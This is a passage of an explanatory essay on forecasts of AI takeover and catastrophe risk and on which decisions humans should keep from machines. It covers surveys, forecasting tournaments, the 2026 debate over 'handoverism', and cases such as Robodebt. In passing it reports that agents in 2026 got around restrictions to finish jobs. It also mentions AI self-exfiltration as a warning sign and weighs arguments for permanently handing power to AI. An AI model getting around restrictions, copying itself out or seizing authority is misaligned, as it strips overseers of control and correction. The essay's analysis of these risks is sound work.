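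| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median answer about losing control is twice as high as the one about AI advances in general. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one way that AI advances could lead to disaster. A specific cause is probably easier to picture, which makes it seem more likely. The medians overstate this effect, since people tend to answer in round numbers and the means differ by only about three points. A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians, though.

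Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. That is roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so a researcher who had that in mind and one who was thinking of extinction could both have answered 5%. That figure is a median, and individual answers varied widely. Across four questions about extremely bad outcomes, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

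In a part of the survey closer to the idea of a takeover, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not, but 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals. The incidents of 2026 fit both answers, since agents often found ways around restrictions, but mostly to finish a job.

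### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in dangers to humanity. Most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of an earlier tournament run for American intelligence agencies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For several months the participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

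Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The organisers had hoped the two groups would come to agree, but the groups did not.

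Both questions are about deaths, so neither forecast would cover a future in which people slowly handed every important decision to machines and lived long, comfortable lives. The tournament is therefore much better evidence of how dangerous participants think AI is than of who they think will be in charge.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050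 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

It is easy to misread those dates as the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not. They leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The question also covers only what AI will be able to do. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Most of them apparently don't see very capable AI as the beginning of a takeover.

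Other experts sound more alarmed, partly because they answered a different question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, which is far less than a takeover.

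In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). A colleague had just resigned over similar fears. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, and he considered the risk from current models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026).

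His estimate is further from the 2023 survey than it looks. A total chance P spread evenly over n years gives a yearly chance of:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years averages about 1% a year. The surveyed researchers' median of 5% in 100 years averages about 0.05% a year, one-twentieth as much. The researchers' figure also includes disempowerment, while Hubinger's covers only death.

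Some people called his post fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But well-known people outside the company have given similar figures for years, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. They are personal judgements, and so was Carlsmith's more detailed calculation.

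Anthropic's employees also expect much faster AI progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff but only 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought it could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The samples included 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

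In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree more about how quickly AI will improve than about what would happen if it did. Something similar may be true of takeover, but these questions were about work and the economy, so the answers don't show whether it is.

### What the public fears

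In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This doesn't mean that 73% expect it to happen, since even someone who saw a 2% chance of extinction would have good reason to be very concerned.

The Quinnipiac poll also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because many people have both fears and Quinnipiac made them pick one.

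*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. These answers don't show how likely people think it is that control will fail.

Fear of dependence is also common. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that the most widespread fears were job losses (64%) and "cognitive dependency" (56%), or relying on AI to do one's thinking.

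General worry about AI has also grown. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Using AI does not seem to make people much less worried. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

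### Why do informed people disagree?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Some of this gap comes from definitions, since "doom" means extinction to some people and loss of control to others. But people who agree on a definition can still give very different estimates.

One reason is that they start from different past cases. No technology has ever taken power from the people who made it, which suggests a very low starting estimate. Humans, on the other hand, came to dominate other animals by being more capable, which suggests a higher one. Suppose that an economist starts at 1% and a safety researcher at 30%, and they agree that the incidents of 2026 were three times as likely to happen if AI is truly dangerous. Each should then update in the same way:

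new odds = old odds × 3

The economist's estimate rises to about 3% and the safety researcher's to about 56%. Both accepted the same evidence and reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates grew from 29 percentage points to 53. This may partly explain why months of debate didn't lead the tournament's two groups to agree.

Estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among an audience at Harvard. The question was adapted from one that had produced an estimate of 5% among AI researchers. People who attend an event about AI risk are unusually likely to be worried about it already.

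The same thing could have happened less visibly in the researchers' survey. Suppose a quarter of all AI researchers saw a risk of at least 10%, and 24% of them replied, compared with 12% of the rest. The overall response rate would be 15%, the actual figure, but 40% of the replies would come from the worried quarter. Nobody knows whether the replies were skewed in this way or in the opposite direction.

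*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas tended to be the least worried. Unfamiliarity may explain some of their lack of concern, but people who already think a danger is far-fetched also have little reason to read about it. Gallow and Thorstad, who know the argument for takeover risk well, still find it weak.

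### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI's performance. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
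|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 made a bigger mistake about mathematics. They thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of those, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers also gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many of the researchers had no settled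 view.

Newer forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that well-known forecasters shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in 2026.

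The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that does not show that their higher estimates of danger are more accurate. On the tournament's climate questions, specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were less accurate. They may simply expect rapid change in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

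The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the most accurate participants disagreed about the long-term risks. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

Predicting a takeover requires much more than predicting what AI can do. A forecaster also has to judge what goals AI systems will learn in training, whether people will notice problems in time, and how institutions will respond. Someone who correctly predicted every result in the table could still be badly wrong about all three.

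Waiting will not quickly show whose forecast is better either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover within ten years and another gives 1%. If no takeover happens in that time, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence will favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It would be easier to check forecasts of earlier steps, such as an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and continuing to run there for a month without its makers' permission.

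## Should people keep some decisions even if machines decide better?

Even if machines decide better, people have good reason to keep choosing what a society should aim for, and to keep the power to take back any decision they have delegated. The case for delegating is strong when the person who delegates bears the result and can change her mind. It is weaker when the decision binds people who never agreed to it, and weakest when nobody can undo the decision.

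### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (25 November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a common view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees agree. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

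Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he has said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them worse than AI would.

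Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between governing a society and completing a task. He wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). His view on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program was mixed, though he thought it clearly desirable in many cases. He also said society might need to limit how freely AI builds the next generation of AI.

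Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken up for human control, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Their stated positions therefore agree with that of Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, but he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

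Axios stood by its report and pointed out that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks those remarks and other statements by Anthropic's leaders make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. But most of the remarks Mills quotes are about particular tasks, so they are compatible with Amodei's denial. Autonomous weapons are harder to reconcile with the denial, because killing an enemy is both a task and one of the gravest things a government does.

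Taxation shows the same difficulty. A machine could handle the whole task of setting income tax to raise $3 trillion while reducing growth as little as possible, but setting taxes is also part of governing. Amodei's distinction works for cars and cancer drugs, but it helps little with the decisions that worry people most.

### Pope Leo XIV on responsibility

Four weeks earlier, Pope Leo XIV had told AI researchers at the Vatican that decisions on some subjects must never be delegated: human life, freedom and the use of force (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). His explanation was milder. These decisions must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", in the English version given by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. A judge who carefully reviewed a sentence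 proposed by a machine could meet that standard, but one who approved a hundred a day could not, because the oversight would not be effective.

The Pope also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to "confront a faceless entity". This is a good objection to any scheme in which victims can sue only the AI. It applies less to the A-corps proposal, which aims to ensure somebody with money is liable.

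He began, however, by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined. Many people who build AI apparently disagree. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he rejects it himself. If the consensus were correct, there would be little point in asking which decisions people should keep, but one industry's shared intuition is weak evidence about what eight billion people will accept.

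### The case for letting machines decide

People can make very bad decisions, and these often harm others. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City judges who decided whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. They estimated that a program ranking defendants by risk could cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no rise in crime. The result comes from a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But even if the true reduction is only half as large, the judges were jailing many more people than was necessary to keep crime at the same level.

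Machines may also be less biased. A 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that American lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more for mortgages than other borrowers with the same risk, and that the extra charge was about 40% smaller when online lenders' algorithms set the price than when face-to-face lenders did. The version published in 2022 found an improvement for only some types of loan. Programs that learn from past decisions can also learn the bias in them. Machines may reduce corruption too, since a program has no relatives to favor when it awards government contracts, but the person who controls its settings may.

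The argument for letting machines decide is strongest when a bad decision harms strangers. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If self-driving cars halved the death rate, people who insisted on driving themselves to keep their independence would cause up to 20,000 avoidable deaths a year, many of them other people's. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, made the same point about war. In remarks quoted in *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013), she asked whether people can ethically refuse to let computers decide who should live and die if computers turn out to be much better at it.

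Ó hÉigeartaigh is sympathetic to delegating decisions. He deliberately leaves many moral questions, such as what to eat, to people who know more than he does, and occasionally checks their reasoning. But he worries about how large machines' rare mistakes can be. His example is two simple pricing programs that bid against each other until a book about flies was priced at $23 million.

Suppose a human adviser gets one decision in ten wrong, and each mistake costs £100. Over 10,000 decisions the mistakes cost £100,000. A machine that is right 99.99% of the time makes one mistake, so it does better unless that mistake costs more than £100,000. Most household decisions couldn't lose that much, because a household has only so much to lose. There is no such limit on the losses from a government's decisions, which can start a war or ruin a currency, and people can learn little from 9,999 good decisions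 about how bad the one mistake might be.

### The case for keeping them

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that a computer can calculate which option best meets a goal, but that choosing the goal takes judgement, which comes from having lived a human life. He thought there were jobs that computers should not do even if they could.

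Economists' standard formula for the tax rate on the highest incomes illustrates the difference:

Top rate = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e)

Here e measures how much high earners reduce their reported income when the tax rate goes up, and a measures how quickly top earners thin out as income rises. Both are facts about the world, and a machine might estimate them better than any civil servant. But g is a value judgment about how much an extra dollar matters in the hands of a top earner, compared with the government. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who set out the case for the formula in 2011, took a as 1.5 and e as 0.25 for the United States. With those figures, the best rate is 73% if g is zero and 40% if g is 0.75. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore still differ by 33 percentage points, and more computing power can't settle the disagreement because it is about values.

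Today's models can discuss the right value of g about as thoughtfully as most people, so Weizenbaum's claim that machines lack judgement is weaker than it was in 1976. His claim that they shouldn't choose holds up better, because it doesn't depend on their choosing badly. Pope Leo XIV (2026) took a similar view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his letter on AI, where he wrote that these systems do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. But human judgement can also harm the person being judged, as when a bank manager turns down a borrower out of dislike.

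The legal philosopher John Danaher has a political version of the argument, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for rule by algorithm. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in making it and can understand how it came about.
2. Algorithms that decide better than people tend to push people out of the process, and they are often too complicated to follow.
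3. Relying on them therefore undermines legitimacy, even when the results are good.

Few voters can follow a central bank's economic models, yet few conclude that interest rates are illegitimate, which suggests that the first step sets too high a standard. But Britain's government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Parliament can change the law that gives the bank its independence. Citizens don't need to understand every decision if they can understand the goal and replace the people responsible for it. Danaher considered remedies such as human review and pairing people with machines, but he doubted they would be enough, for much the same reason that Bainbridge's operators could not check a computer that made better decisions than they did.

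Running one's own life also has value. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, improve only with use. This argument supports a saver's right to pick a bad fund, but not a driver's right to endanger strangers or a lender's right to go on using a bad scoring system. It also supports people who would rather not decide, since someone may want to hand her savings to software and spend the afternoon in the garden.

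The last argument is that handing over a decision could lead to mistakes that nobody can fix. People who keep a decision may get it wrong for decades and then change their minds, as they did about slavery and votes for women. Weizenbaum warned against using computers where the side effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee. The argument applies even if the machine seems to decide better than people when they hand over, because they might be wrong about that, and the machine or its makers might later change.

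### Three decisions about money

Suppose a saver lets software choose her investment fund, a lender lets it refuse loans, and a government lets it set income tax. In each case the software makes better decisions on average than the people it replaced.

| | Choosing a fund | Refusing a loan | Setting taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | The saver | The lender, but not the applicant | At most a majority of voters |
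| Who bears the result? | Mostly the saver | Mostly the applicant | Everybody, including children and people who voted against |
| Can anyone reverse it? | She can change funds, though she can't recover past losses | The applicant can go elsewhere, unless other lenders use the same score | The next budget can, if people still control the budget |
| Who answers for it? | The company, for bad advice but not for a falling market | The lender | Ministers, at the next election |

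The saver has the easiest decision to hand over. She tells the service how much risk she can stand, and although it may measure this badly, the preference is hers. If she dislikes the result, she can leave the service. She still has to pass the five tests of control, and the one she is most likely to fail over time is being able to manage without the software.

The lender can reasonably say that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff did. That is a good reason for the lender and for applicants as a group to accept the software, but it doesn't tell a woman who scored 590, when the cut-off was 600, whether the software mistook someone else's unpaid bill for hers. She didn't consent to being assessed this way, but the law gives her some of the protection that consent would have. American lenders have to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and people in the European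 Union can generally ask for a human to review a significant automated decision about them. These rights make the software's use fairer without banning it. They would help her much less if every lender bought the same score, because she would have nowhere else to apply.

Taxation differs from both cases. The saver delegated because the software would get her more of what she wants. Voters want different things, and settling their disagreement about g is a large part of what elections are for. A government that let software set the top rate would have to either choose g itself or let the software choose it too. If the government chooses g, people have kept the decision that matters. If the software chooses it, those who lose by the choice can't switch to another supplier, as the saver can, or ask an official to review it, as the borrower can, because they have to pay the tax and the software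 has the final word.

Even if the software could work out g by surveying the public, somebody would still have to decide whose answers count, how to weigh a strong objection from a few people against mild approval from many, and what to do when people change their minds during the debate. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even very advanced AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

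Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can go wrong when a government automates even the arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019 it spread people's yearly income evenly across the year to check whether they had claimed too much in benefits. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when she earned nothing. The program would then send her a demand to repay her benefits. The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

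This was a simple rule that officials chose, and a good AI model would probably have spotted the flaw. The scheme ended because people who received the demands could go to court, and because ministers and officials had to explain themselves to a commission. If an AI system had designed and run the scheme with final authority, the victims would have had to persuade the system that it was wrong. A system that reasons well may be easy to persuade, but it is also less likely to have sent the demands.

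### Handing over power for good

The hardest case is one in which people knowingly and collectively agree to hand over power permanently. Some people in Silicon Valley call support for this "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it shared their values. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support some kind of handover. This is a rough guess by someone who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, but it suggests that the idea has more than a few supporters.

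A handover could count as self-government for several reasons. Forbidding a people to make this decision would leave them less free, and it isn't obvious who has the right to forbid it. Every generation also binds its successors, by building cities, borrowing money and writing constitutions. And the alternative might be worse. Someone who expects a war between rival AI systems might sensibly vote to put one trustworthy system in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the idea of a handover deeply unwanted but knows of no better plan except not building superintelligent AI.

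However, that last reason makes the consent doubtful, because people who hand over power to keep competitors from overtaking them are agreeing under pressure.

Philosophers argued about permanent transfers of power long before computers. Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people could escape violence by authorising a ruler and treating everything the ruler did as their own act. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself by that promise and so can no longer be sovereign. Mill argued that contracts in which someone sells himself into slavery shouldn't be enforced, because freedom can't include being "free not to be free". He also objected to rule by a perfectly good and wise despot with "superhuman mental activity", because the people under such a ruler would be "mentally passive".

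Rousseau and Mill are more convincing about what happens after the vote than about the vote itself. Choosing to hand over power could be a real act of self-government, but it would be the last one, and most of the people it affected would have had no part in it. Suppose that 60% of adults vote for a handover, that adults' ages are spread evenly from 18 to 82, and that everybody dies at 82. After t years, the share of adults who voted for it is:

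0.6 × (1 − t ÷ 64)

After 11 years they are a minority, and after 64 years none of them is alive. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in 1789 and concluded that laws should lapse after 19 years. Most democracies did not adopt his rule, but they do let later generations amend the constitution. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish democracy. That also restricts future voters, but it is meant to preserve their power to choose, which a permanent handover would remove.

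Newfoundland came close to such a handover in 1934. It was then a self-governing dominion, like Canada, with crushing debts and a reputation for corrupt politics. Without asking the voters, its elected legislature asked Britain to suspend its constitution, and a governor and six appointed commissioners took over. The public finances recovered during the Second World War, but Newfoundlanders elected no government of their own for 15 years, and in 1948 they narrowly voted to join Canada. They got that vote because Britain was willing to give up control, and they could have done little if it had refused.

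An AI with permanent power would be in Britain's position. If it returned power whenever people asked, they would only have delegated it, though on an unusually large scale. If it returned power only when it judged that wise, the outcome would depend on whether people had judged the AI correctly at the start. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that they had. The safety tests of 2026 can't establish this even for much weaker systems.

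It is also unclear who could agree on humanity's behalf. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Such an assembly could fairly decide the pace, because a later one could change it, but it would need far more authority to make a decision that nobody could ever reverse.

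A handover that lapsed unless people renewed it every ten years would keep most of the benefits of a trustworthy AI. But people might cancel it in a panic, or because a demagogue told them to. They would also have to keep paying enough trained judges, tax officials and engineers to run the country if the vote went against the AI, even while the AI did their jobs.
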